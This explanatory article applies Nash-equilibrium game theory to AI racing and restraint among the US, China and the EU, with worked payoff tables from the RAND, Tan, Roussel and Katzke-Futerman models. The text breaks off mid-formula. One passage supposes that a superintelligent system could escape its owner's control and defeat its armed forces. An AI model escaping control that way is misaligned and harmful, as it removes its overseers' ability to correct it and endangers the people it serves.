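# Nash-equilibrium models of AI policy among the EU, the US and China

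## What a Nash equilibrium says about national AI policy

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John Nash defined it in 1950 as a graduate student at Princeton. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes how the idea began in a one-page paper and became central to economics and much of social science. Earlier theory had dealt mainly with two-person contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash's definition covers any number of participants and any mixture of shared and opposed interests, so it suits relations between states, where two rival governments can each want to beat the other while both want to avoid a disaster.

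Researchers have used the Nash equilibrium to study whether governments will race (speed up AI development at the expense of safety), show restraint (develop AI at a pace that allows for safety work) or pause. Most published models have two players, usually the United States and China. The European Union appears mainly in separate models of regulation.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player can be anything that acts on consistent preferences, from a bee to a firm to a country. Treating a country as one player means giving it a single ranking of outcomes, which is a large simplification. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a halt to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human thinking. They concede that the US governing party also plays a game at home, with a presidential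 election every four years, which can favour short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do in every position that could arise in the game. If each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, its strategy is a single decision to race or restrain. Game theorists call such a game simultaneous, even if the countries choose at different times. For example, Washington could settle its programme in March and Beijing in September, and the game would be simultaneous as long as neither knew what the other had chosen.

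A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. A government's payoff therefore includes any fear of an accident, along with prestige and military security, which answers the common objection that governments care about safety as well as winning. Much of the dispute over AI races is about how large that fear is, and therefore about the payoffs. In the simplest games only the order of the payoffs matters, so 4 is better than 2 but not twice as good, and 400 would do as well as 4. When chance is involved, as when a government weighs a small risk of catastrophe against a likely lead, the payoffs must also reflect how strongly it prefers one outcome to another.

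A best reply is the choice that pays a player most, given what the others choose. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's choice is a best reply to the rest. For two countries with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair of choices (a*, b*) is an equilibrium when

u₁(a*, b*) ≥ u₁(a, b*) for every choice a open to country 1, and

u₂(a*, b*) ≥ u₂(a*, b) for every choice b open to country 2.

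Each line holds the other country's choice fixed. Most of the misunderstandings about equilibria start there.

### Three games and their equilibria

Suppose the US and China each rank racing alone best (4), followed by mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (2), and restraining while the rival races (0). The numbers are illustrative. The Stanford entry uses the same four in the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, in which two arrested robbers must each decide whether to confess. In each cell below, the US payoff comes first, and bold marks an equilibrium.

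| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | **2, 2** |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither country would gain by switching while the other stays put. A switch by the US moves the outcome up or down a column, and a switch by China moves it along a row. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because the US can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. If only one country restrains, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by racing, so neither of those cells is an equilibrium. If both race, either country would lower its payoff from 2 to 0 by restraining, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

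Racing is also dominant here, because the US gets 4 rather than 3 if China restrains itself, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general pattern as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose racing, so the US can decide without working out China's intentions.

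Now swap the top two numbers, so that each country likes mutual restraint even better than racing alone.

| Trust game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | **4, 4** | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |

Each side's best reply is now to do whatever its rival does, so two cells are Nash equilibria. Many authors call this game the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it with an unreliable partner goes hungry.

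If the payoffs are read as amounts rather than ranks, restraining is the better choice for the US only if it thinks the probability that China will restrain is above two thirds. Let p be the probability the US assigns to China restraining. The expected payoff is 4p from restraining and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from restraining and 2.5 from racing. It therefore races, although it would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call the racing equilibrium "risk-dominant" in such a case. The general condition is T + P > R + S, which here is 5 > 4.

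The last game is the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome, and giving way to a racing rival is the second worst.

| Chicken | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **US races** | **4, 2** | 0, 0 |

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates the game of chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the rival does. In each of the two marked equilibria, one country races and the other gives way, and each country prefers to be the one that races.

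Chicken has a further equilibrium in what game theorists call mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed odds. If each country races with probability one third, both options pay the other country 8/3 on average, and neither gains by changing its odds. They would still end up racing each other one time in nine. (The trust game has a mixed equilibrium too, at the two-thirds mark worked out above.)

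Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking at most tasks. They get either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, depending on how the damage from racing compares with the gain. They regard the conditions for chicken as generally unrealistic in their setting. This fits their payoffs, in which both countries suffer the damage as soon as either one races, so a country whose rival is already racing does no further harm by joining in. Giving way could become the best reply if a second racer made catastrophe more likely, a possibility they leave to future work.

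Babic and Wong firmly favor the stag hunt model because one country's use of an AI model leaves it available to others, and because cooperation can yield more than working alone. Their argument is weaker than it looks, since a military lead built on software may be hard to share even when the software is easy to share. The conclusion therefore depends on how much governments value that lead, which the essay does not try to estimate.

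### Stable, good and predicted

It is tempting to hear "racing is the equilibrium" as "racing is wise" or "racing is what will happen". Neither follows.

Holt and Roth describe strategies as stable if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced theirs at the same moment. They also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party wants to keep as long as the others do. This reading matters for treaties because no court can reliably compel Washington or Beijing to honour one. In the theory, inspections and penalties can still help by becoming part of the game and changing its payoffs.

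A stable outcome can be bad for everyone involved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is the only outcome that is worse for both countries than some other outcome. The trust game has two equilibria, and both countries prefer the same one. Even an outcome that both countries like may be bad for the world, because the table contains only their payoffs. Effects on Brazil or Nigeria count only as far as the US or China cares about them.

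Holt and Roth give two ways in which a Nash equilibrium might predict behavior. Players who are rational enough might work it out for themselves, or players might adjust to one another over time until nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Both are doubtful for a contest that happens only once. The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of whether people play the equilibrium. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times. In that experiment and many later ones, people often cooperated, at least to some degree. In other games, play settles on the equilibrium quickly.

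Holt and Roth add that many military and political conflicts are unique to their time and place, so the players have no record to learn from and must guess what the other side thinks, and what it thinks they think. A contest over AGI between two great powers looks very much like such a conflict. Roussel and colleagues claim only to show which outcomes are stable given the incentives, not to predict what a rival will do.

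The strength of a forecast also depends on the game. If racing is the dominant strategy, an analyst who trusts the payoffs has good grounds to expect a race. In a trust game, the analyst also needs to know what each government believes about the other, which the payoff table does not show. An equilibrium can be useful even when it fails as a forecast. If two countries show restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, each always has an incentive to race, so the analyst should expect the arrangement to take constant effort to maintain.

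A stable equilibrium can also be tense. Two countries in a racing equilibrium may be spending heavily, skipping safety tests and expecting the worst of each other, yet the outcome is stable because neither will stop first. In a game of chicken, the country that yields holds back only because it expects its rival to keep racing, and it would start racing as soon as it thought the rival was about to yield. An equilibrium lasts only as long as the payoffs behind it, and an accident, a technical breakthrough or a new leader can change those suddenly.

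### Changing alone and changing together

In a Nash equilibrium, no country can gain by changing its policy alone, but two countries might still both gain by changing theirs together. Abraham and colleagues describe this as a trap in their model, in which two countries such as the US and China can reach a position that neither can leave alone without losing, though both would benefit from leaving together.

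Game theorists have proposed stricter tests than Nash equilibrium. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed the "strong" Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by changing strategies together (Moreno and Wooders 1996). Mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test because both countries would gain by switching to restraint together. But Moreno and Wooders find the test too demanding because it counts joint changes that would not last. Joint restraint is one such change, since each country would then gain by racing again.

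Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, showed that when players can talk freely but cannot bind themselves, a self-enforcing agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. They proposed a "coalition-proof" standard, which tests an equilibrium only against joint changes that would themselves hold. Of the racing equilibria in the first two tables, the one in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard, because a joint move to restraint would not last. The one in the trust game fails it, because two countries that move to restraint together both want to stay there. In Chicken, the countries have no joint change to agree on, because any move from either marked cell would leave one of them worse off.

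The difference matters for diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, negotiators have to change the payoffs, because a promise to restrain is "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for words that nothing enforces. Even if Beijing convinces Washington that it will keep its promise, Washington does better by racing, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Taking turns does not help either. If the US restrained first, in full view, China's best reply would still be to race, so a US government that foresees this races from the start. In a trust game, each side wants to keep the bargain if it expects the other to, so talks that changed those expectations might be enough, though changing them is hard.

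### Turning AI policy into a strategy

A national AI policy involves many decisions, on matters such as research funding, chip exports, testing rules and military use, but a Nash-equilibrium model includes only one or two of them.

The choice these models most commonly give countries is how fast to develop AI. Abraham and colleagues let each country pick "baseline" or "accelerated" development, where acceleration means shifting resources away from reducing risk. Roussel and colleagues let each country race or pause, with a safety level of 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race, so a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide than a sliding scale would be, but acknowledge that a third option, continued development with more attention to safety, would be more realistic and might be rational under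 narrow conditions.

"Restrain" therefore covers different policies in different papers. For Abraham and colleagues, it means ordinary development without the extra haste. Roussel and colleagues describe a temporary pause, but in their formulas two pausing countries' chances of winning still add up to one, so one of them always develops the technology. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that exactly one country develops AGI. Both models compare a hurried route with a more careful one, and neither can show whether a permanent ban would be stable because neither includes an outcome in which nobody builds the technology.

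When the policy is regulation, the natural strategy is a level of strictness, which can take too many values for a two-by-two table. Each government has a best reply to any level of strictness abroad, and an equilibrium is a pair of levels that are best replies to each other. If, for illustration, each government's best reply on a scale from 0 to 10 is 2 plus half the other's level, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 4, since 2 plus half of 4 is 4. At any other pair of levels, at least one government would do better by changing its own. The important assumption in such a model is whether stricter rules abroad lead a government to tighten its own rules or to loosen them to attract business.

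A model can let a government sabotage its rival's project, for example with a cyberattack on the rival's data centres. The government can watch first and strike later, so its strategy becomes a conditional plan, such as "restrain, and sabotage the rival if it races". If the rival believes the threat, racing may no longer be its best reply, and the sabotage need never happen. A model that leaves out sabotage cannot show this effect, whatever its payoffs.

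### Why most models have two players

Part of the reason for modeling two states instead of three is that the game is simpler. If each player has two options, two players have four possible combinations of choices and three players have eight. With three players, any two can also act together against the third. Roussel and colleagues give a more substantive reason: the computing infrastructure and talent needed for ASI are so concentrated that two states are a fair approximation for now.

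Modelling only two players may make restraint look more rational than it is. Roussel and colleagues, drawing on an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, expect that more players would shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. Abraham and colleagues also note that their two-country model leaves out other states and private firms. In their model, governments decide and companies follow, which is a strong assumption about either country.

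In these models, the United States promotes its own AI developers and uses export controls to keep advanced technology from its rivals. China is a competitor with the same two options and usually the same payoffs, although Abraham and colleagues note evidence that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced systems. Modellers treat the European Union, a bloc of member states, as one government. It adopted the AI Act, a comprehensive law on AI risks, in 2024, and it usually appears in the models as a regulator and less often as a competitor to build AGI.

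## The case that racing is each country's best reply

The popular argument for racing is that a country that stops alone gives its rival the lead. If the United States slows down, the argument goes, China won't, and China will win. Alvin Wang Graylin, who rejects the argument, sums it up in similar words in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used it against an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues recount that the institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the statement came out.

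The argument is incomplete in this form. It rests on a prediction of what China will do and an assumption that coming second is bad, but it doesn't weigh the harm of coming second against the downsides of racing. Abraham and colleagues weigh the two in a model with four numbers, which makes it possible to state exactly when the argument holds.

### The RAND model step by step

In a simultaneous game, two countries each choose once whether to restrain or race, and one of them develops AGI first. The first mover receives A, the value of developing and using the technology, discounted over time and adjusted for uncertainty. The second mover receives B, the value of adopting what the other country built.

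If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If one restrains while the other races, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one country races, both suffer a shared harm c when AGI arrives, even if the restrained country comes first. This harm covers misuse of AI to build weapons, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

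The expected payoffs are then:

- both restrain: 0.5A + 0.5B each
- one races alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c for the racer, and xA + (1 − x)B − c for its rival
- both race: 0.5A + 0.5B − c each

Take a country whose rival restrains. If it switches from restraint to racing, its payoff changes by

(1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first term on the right is the racing gain, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). It is the improvement in the country's chance of coming first, multiplied by the first-mover advantage. Against a restrained rival, the country does better by racing if g is greater than c.

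Now take a country whose rival is already racing. If it races too, its payoff changes by

(0.5A + 0.5B − c) − (xA + (1 − x)B − c) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = g.

The shared damage does not affect the choice, because the rival's racing has already caused it. As long as coming first is worth more than coming second, g is positive, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival, however large the damage.

When g exceeds c, racing is therefore dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would be better off by c if both showed restraint than if both raced.

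Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds the cost of 10.

| c = 10 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **US races** | 66, 34 | **50, 50** |

If China restrains, the US gets 66 by racing and 60 by restraining. If China races, the US gets 50 by racing and 34 by restraining. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each ends up with 50. Their chances of winning are even, as they would have been under mutual restraint, but racing has lowered each country's payoff by 10.

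Because c is an expected cost, a value of 10 could stand for a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that loses 1,000, ten times the 100 that winning is worth. A government can take such a disaster fully into account and still find that racing is dominant, provided it thinks the disaster unlikely enough.

### Above the threshold

Now double the cost to 20 and leave the rest alone.

| c = 20 | China restrains | China races |
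|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | **60, 60** | 24, 56 |
| **US races** | 56, 24 | **40, 40** |

A country that races alone now gets 56, less than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Whenever c exceeds g, the model has both equilibria and is a trust game.

If China restrains, the US loses 4 by racing, and if China races, the US gains 16 by racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the US thinks China is at least 80 per cent likely to restrain. In general, the required probability is g/c. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or restrain will race until c reaches twice g. In the example, it would still race when c is between 16 and 32, even though racing is no longer dominant in that range.

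Abraham and colleagues describe the threshold as a comparison between the risks and the first-mover advantage, which is looser than their formula. The first-mover advantage in the example is 80, but racing is dominant only while the cost c is below 16, because racing raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Even if racing made victory certain, the threshold g would be only half the first-mover advantage. A government that compared c with the whole advantage would mistake many trust games for prisoner's dilemmas.

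Roussel and colleagues, who argue that a moratorium can be rational, find that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found earlier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is the dominant strategy for two equally capable and well-informed countries in a winner-takes-all contest, unless the harm from losing control of the technology would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.

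None of these quantities is known, so a government has to act on what it believes about them. RAND has run exercises in which participants plan a US response to the development of AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who saw AGI as giving a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This matches the model's prediction for people who believe A − B is high, but it isn't evidence that their belief was correct.

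### The assumptions the RAND authors flag

Abraham and colleagues are open about how much they have simplified. They name the following assumptions as ones that could change the result.

| Assumption | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| Coming first pays more than coming second | The second country learns from the first and does better |
| Racing improves the odds of coming first | Small accidents cause a public backlash that stalls development |
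| Racing raises the risk | Risk does not depend on speed |
| Both countries have the same payoffs | One gains more from winning, or shifts more of the damage onto others |
| The damage is the same whether one country races or both do | Two racers make a catastrophe more likely than one |
| The damage is unrelated to the size of the prize | A larger prize comes with a larger or smaller danger |
| Development and widespread use bring one combined payoff | Countries pursue them as separate strategies |
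| AGI is certain to arrive | It may never arrive |
| Countries choose without seeing each other's choice | One moves first and the other responds |
| Both know all the payoffs and probabilities | Each has private information |
| Both judge the risks alike | They read the same evidence differently |
| There are two players | Other states and private firms also compete |

They relax the single choice themselves in a repeated version of the game, where the returns a country earns before AGI arrives also count.

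Dropping an assumption can reverse or strengthen the case for racing. If coming second were better than coming first, g would be negative and restraint would be the dominant strategy. If speed added no risk, c would be zero and the model would contain no reason against racing.

When payoffs are unequal, one country with g above c is enough to make both race in this model. Suppose the US expects a cost of 10 from a race and China expects 20, with everything else as before. China would hold back if the US did, but racing is dominant for the US. China's best reply is then to race too, which gives it a payoff of 40 instead of 24, so mutual racing is again the only equilibrium.

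The belief that such a country exists could be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about China, which it says may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. It also casts doubt on whether the US has raced consistently, since the US has allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

### When the rival is already racing

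The shared cost drops out of the RAND model when the other country is racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes that cancellation the centre of a theory. He considers two countries close to having AGI, each deciding whether to deploy it before the other does. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, S the share of the value that goes to the follower, D the damage to each country if it is unsafe, and I the leader's investment. The payoffs are

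leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The damage term is the same in both lines, so increasing it doesn't weaken the incentive to lead. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), V is 100, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader can expect −130 and the follower −200. Both lose, but the leader loses 70 less. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and the gap is still 70.

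Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a country deploys despite an expected loss. The region grows as D grows, because a larger D means that more deployments carry an expected loss but doesn't make any of them less attractive than coming second. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

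A government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If the US thinks its AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and China's with probability 0.7, it also expects leading to cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With D at 1,000, that reduction is worth another 100, and a larger D makes it worth more. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both governments can believe that their own AGI would be safer, and the one that fears catastrophe more may then hurry more.

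The follower's payoff in this comparison assumes that the rival deploys. Leaving aside money already spent, both countries get zero in this example if neither deploys, which is far better than −130. Tan deliberately excludes that possibility because he is modeling a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with the RAND model, where the countries choose before the race begins. So the cancellation shows that fear of disaster will not stop a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it does not show that the rival would deploy anyway if the country held back. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let the leader put safety first for as long as it showed the rival to be far behind.

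Restraint by one country might not make the world safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a pause agreed between the US and China could last. In a version of the model where the follower races, cautious rules for the leader, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. Presumably this is because the less careful country wins the race more often. The paper also finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where a joint pause would serve both countries better.

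### When only relative power counts

A different route to the same conclusion changes what governments want. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suppose that in a geopolitical contest a country cares about its capability relative to its rival's more than about absolute safety. They write the "security utility" of country i, competing with country j, as

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ,

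where m is a country's AI capability and ψ (psi), which is greater than zero, measures the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses to do more of it therefore falls behind a rival that does not, and in equilibrium both cut safety to the lowest workable level. Their reason for expecting governments to think this way is one of timing: the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

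Racing is the dominant strategy for every value of ψ, including zero, because the formula has no term for accidents and anything that raises a country's own capability raises its utility. The value of ψ determines whether the countries end up worse off than under mutual restraint. Suppose capability is 10 under restraint and 12 under racing. With ψ at 1.5, mutual restraint gives each country −5 and mutual racing gives −6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ at 0.5, mutual restraint gives 5 and mutual racing gives 6, so both are better off racing. Catalini and colleagues call the contest a prisoner's dilemma for any positive ψ, but on their formula alone that is true only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a government minds a gain by its rival more than it values an equal gain of its own.

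Catalini and colleagues can still say that the race is bad for the world, because they judge it against a global optimum that counts the damage from unsafe AI. But if governments know they will suffer part of that damage, their payoffs should include it too, and the question is again whether g exceeds c. The security-utility argument is best read as a claim that governments in a rivalry act as if c were close to zero. That may well be true of some governments at times, but Catalini and colleagues assume it without testing it.

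They conclude that "slowing down unilaterally is not an option", but they don't recommend recklessness. They expect export controls on chips to buy only time. They propose investing heavily in people's ability to check what AI systems produce, and forming a coalition of democracies that would open its markets only to AI services with proven safety standards. Safety would then bring in money, changing the payoffs so that careful development is no longer the losing choice.

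### Could faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disputes the premise of all the arguments so far that speed is dangerous and countries race despite the danger. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each government is unsure of its rival's capabilities, intentions and limits.

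Kreps starts from the security dilemma, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. One state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe, and if the second state cannot tell defence from attack, it assumes the worst and arms too. Under enough uncertainty, striking early can look safer than waiting. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises, including ones over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because progress sits in code, data and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that can be counted.

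She infers from this that quicker development, if rivals could follow it, would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate crises, forecasting for example how a blockade would affect their own country or how a rival would interpret a military move. Rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

In the RAND model's terms, Kreps argues that speed has a benefit that should be subtracted from c. If the benefit were larger than the damage, c would be negative, and mutual racing would be both the equilibrium and the best outcome for the two countries. Abraham and colleagues consider that case in their appendix and find it implausible.

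Kreps's argument also assumes moderate transparency, which a race may destroy. Governments and leading companies must be able to see one another's test results, computing use or other signs of progress. She admits that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and she suggests that China might prefer secrecy. She proposes that states open up in small, checkable steps, using computing records, hardware audits and measurements of energy use. She is therefore defending fast development in the open, which is quite different from the corner-cutting that the other models call racing.

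Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter, sees speed itself as the problem. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. These policies follow best-reply reasoning, which works against the careful, visible progress that Kreps wants.

The two also disagree about how much time there is. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so a faster pace could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, so hurrying would shorten it only a little and would take away time that developers need for safety work.

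## The case that mutual restraint can be stable

The argument for racing weakens as the damage from a race grows. In the RAND model, once the shared cost c exceeds the racing gain g, neither country wants to race alone, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Some researchers think the US and China are already in that position, so that each would hold back if it expected the other to. Roussel and colleagues argue that a government sufficiently afraid of losing control of ASI should pause even if its rival races.

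### How confident a country must be

Take the RAND example again, with a racing gain of 16, and raise the shared cost to 25.

| c = 25 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | **60, 60** | 19, 51 |
| **US races** | 51, 19 | **35, 35** |

If China exercises restraint, the US gains 9 by doing the same (60 instead of 51). If China races, the US loses 16 by exercising restraint (19 instead of 35). If the US assigns probability p to China exercising restraint, then restraint has the higher expected payoff for the US when 9p > 16(1 − p), or p > 0.64.

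The same steps produce the general threshold of g/c. Against a restrained rival, restraint gains c − g, and against a racing rival it loses g. Restraint therefore pays when

p(c − g) > (1 − p)g, which simplifies to p > g/c.

A larger cost lowers the threshold, but with diminishing effect. With g still at 16, the threshold is 20 per cent at a cost of 80 and 10 per cent at a cost of 160. It never reaches zero, because in this model racing is always the best reply to a racing rival.

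AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the US would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because he did not know whether China would pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma that doubt would not matter, because racing is the best reply whether or not China pauses. A government that thinks its decision depends on China's is describing a trust game, or at least a game in which racing is not dominant.

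In the formula, p is how likely a country thinks its rival is to show restraint, and it can be high even if the country doesn't trust its rival's goodwill. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence without trust. Given the threshold, checks on such a pact need not be perfect, though how well they could work is a separate question. In the example of the US and China, they need to convince each country that the other is about two-thirds likely to show restraint.

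### Why the danger might outweigh the gain

All of this assumes that c is larger than g. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that it must be, using only beliefs that supporters of a race already hold. They argue that a race to ASI makes sense only if ASI would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, and if governments know this. They then argue that both beliefs are reasons not to race.

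A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the AI project that threatens it before the project succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. A lead in AI would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew too fast for others to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a well-controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country that it gave the country over its rivals, which would make a coup far more likely.

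This argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage. It has less force against a government that wants AI for gradual economic and military gains, as Katzke and Futerman accept when they set AGI aside because its benefits might spread slowly. It also doesn't establish a trust game, which requires c to exceed g. They show that the danger grows with the prize, but not that it grows enough to meet that condition, and they decline to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

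They illustrate the trust game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. The game they describe also needs a payoff of 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. The printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. With the corrected payoffs, a country should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

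Elsewhere they describe a security-minded US that is about to develop ASI. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20 per cent chance that China will develop ASI if it holds back, and it considers domination by China as bad as extinction. They conclude that it will go ahead, since 10 per cent is the smaller risk. This is also a trust game, because the US would prefer to hold back if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

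Katzke and Futerman say that a country needs less confidence in its rival's restraint as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so inspections could be far from perfect. This is true in the RAND model, where the gap is c, but it can fail if the gap widens because coming second gets worse. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 10 from mutual restraint and 4 from mutual racing, while a country that races alone gets 7 and one that restrains itself alone gets 2. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that is more than 40 per cent confident that its rival will also restrain itself. Now suppose that subordination to the winner lowers the loser's payoff by a further 4. A country that restrains itself alone always loses, so its payoff falls to −2. Two racers each lose half the time, so their expected payoffs fall to 2. The gap has grown from 6 to 8,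 but the confidence threshold has risen to 57 per cent. A decisive military advantage therefore raises the threshold by making defeat worse, but also lowers it by making the race more dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues also place Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) in the same camp. They credit Young, along with Katzke and Futerman, with moving the debate from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust game by arguing that a race increases threats such as great-power war and loss of control.

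Babic and Wong reach the stag hunt by another route. Their stag, the reward for cooperating, is partly the gains from trade in AI and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation after one side overestimates a threat, or the reckless use of AI in a conflict. Neither is quite the same as holding back development. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the difference between building a technology and using it. Suppose that building the weapons costs 1, and that a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder then gains 1 while its rival loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1. The decision to build is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Once both sides have the weapons, the decision to fire them is, on a few assumptions, a stag hunt. Babic and Wong may likewise be right about how governments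 should use and trade AI without having shown that governments would agree to build it more slowly.

Another argument for restraint is that a country can hardly race alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma they find behind the case for racing, then object that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If China can see the US speeding up and follows, the US cannot expect the payoff for racing alone. In the table above, its real choice might be between 60 for mutual restraint and 35 for a mutual race. This holds only if a government can see its rival's pace and react in time, which the simultaneous game rules out, and if the US doesn't believe China has already decided.

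### Restraint as self-interest

Roussel and colleagues test whether a purely self-interested state could prefer a moratorium. They keep the two choices described earlier, racing with a safety level of 0.85 and pausing with a safety level of 1, and add four quantities:

- the capability gap Δ (delta), which combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy, and is 0 when the countries are level
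- the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all
- the cost of uncontrolled ASI C, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ (sigma), which loosens the link between capability and victory.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

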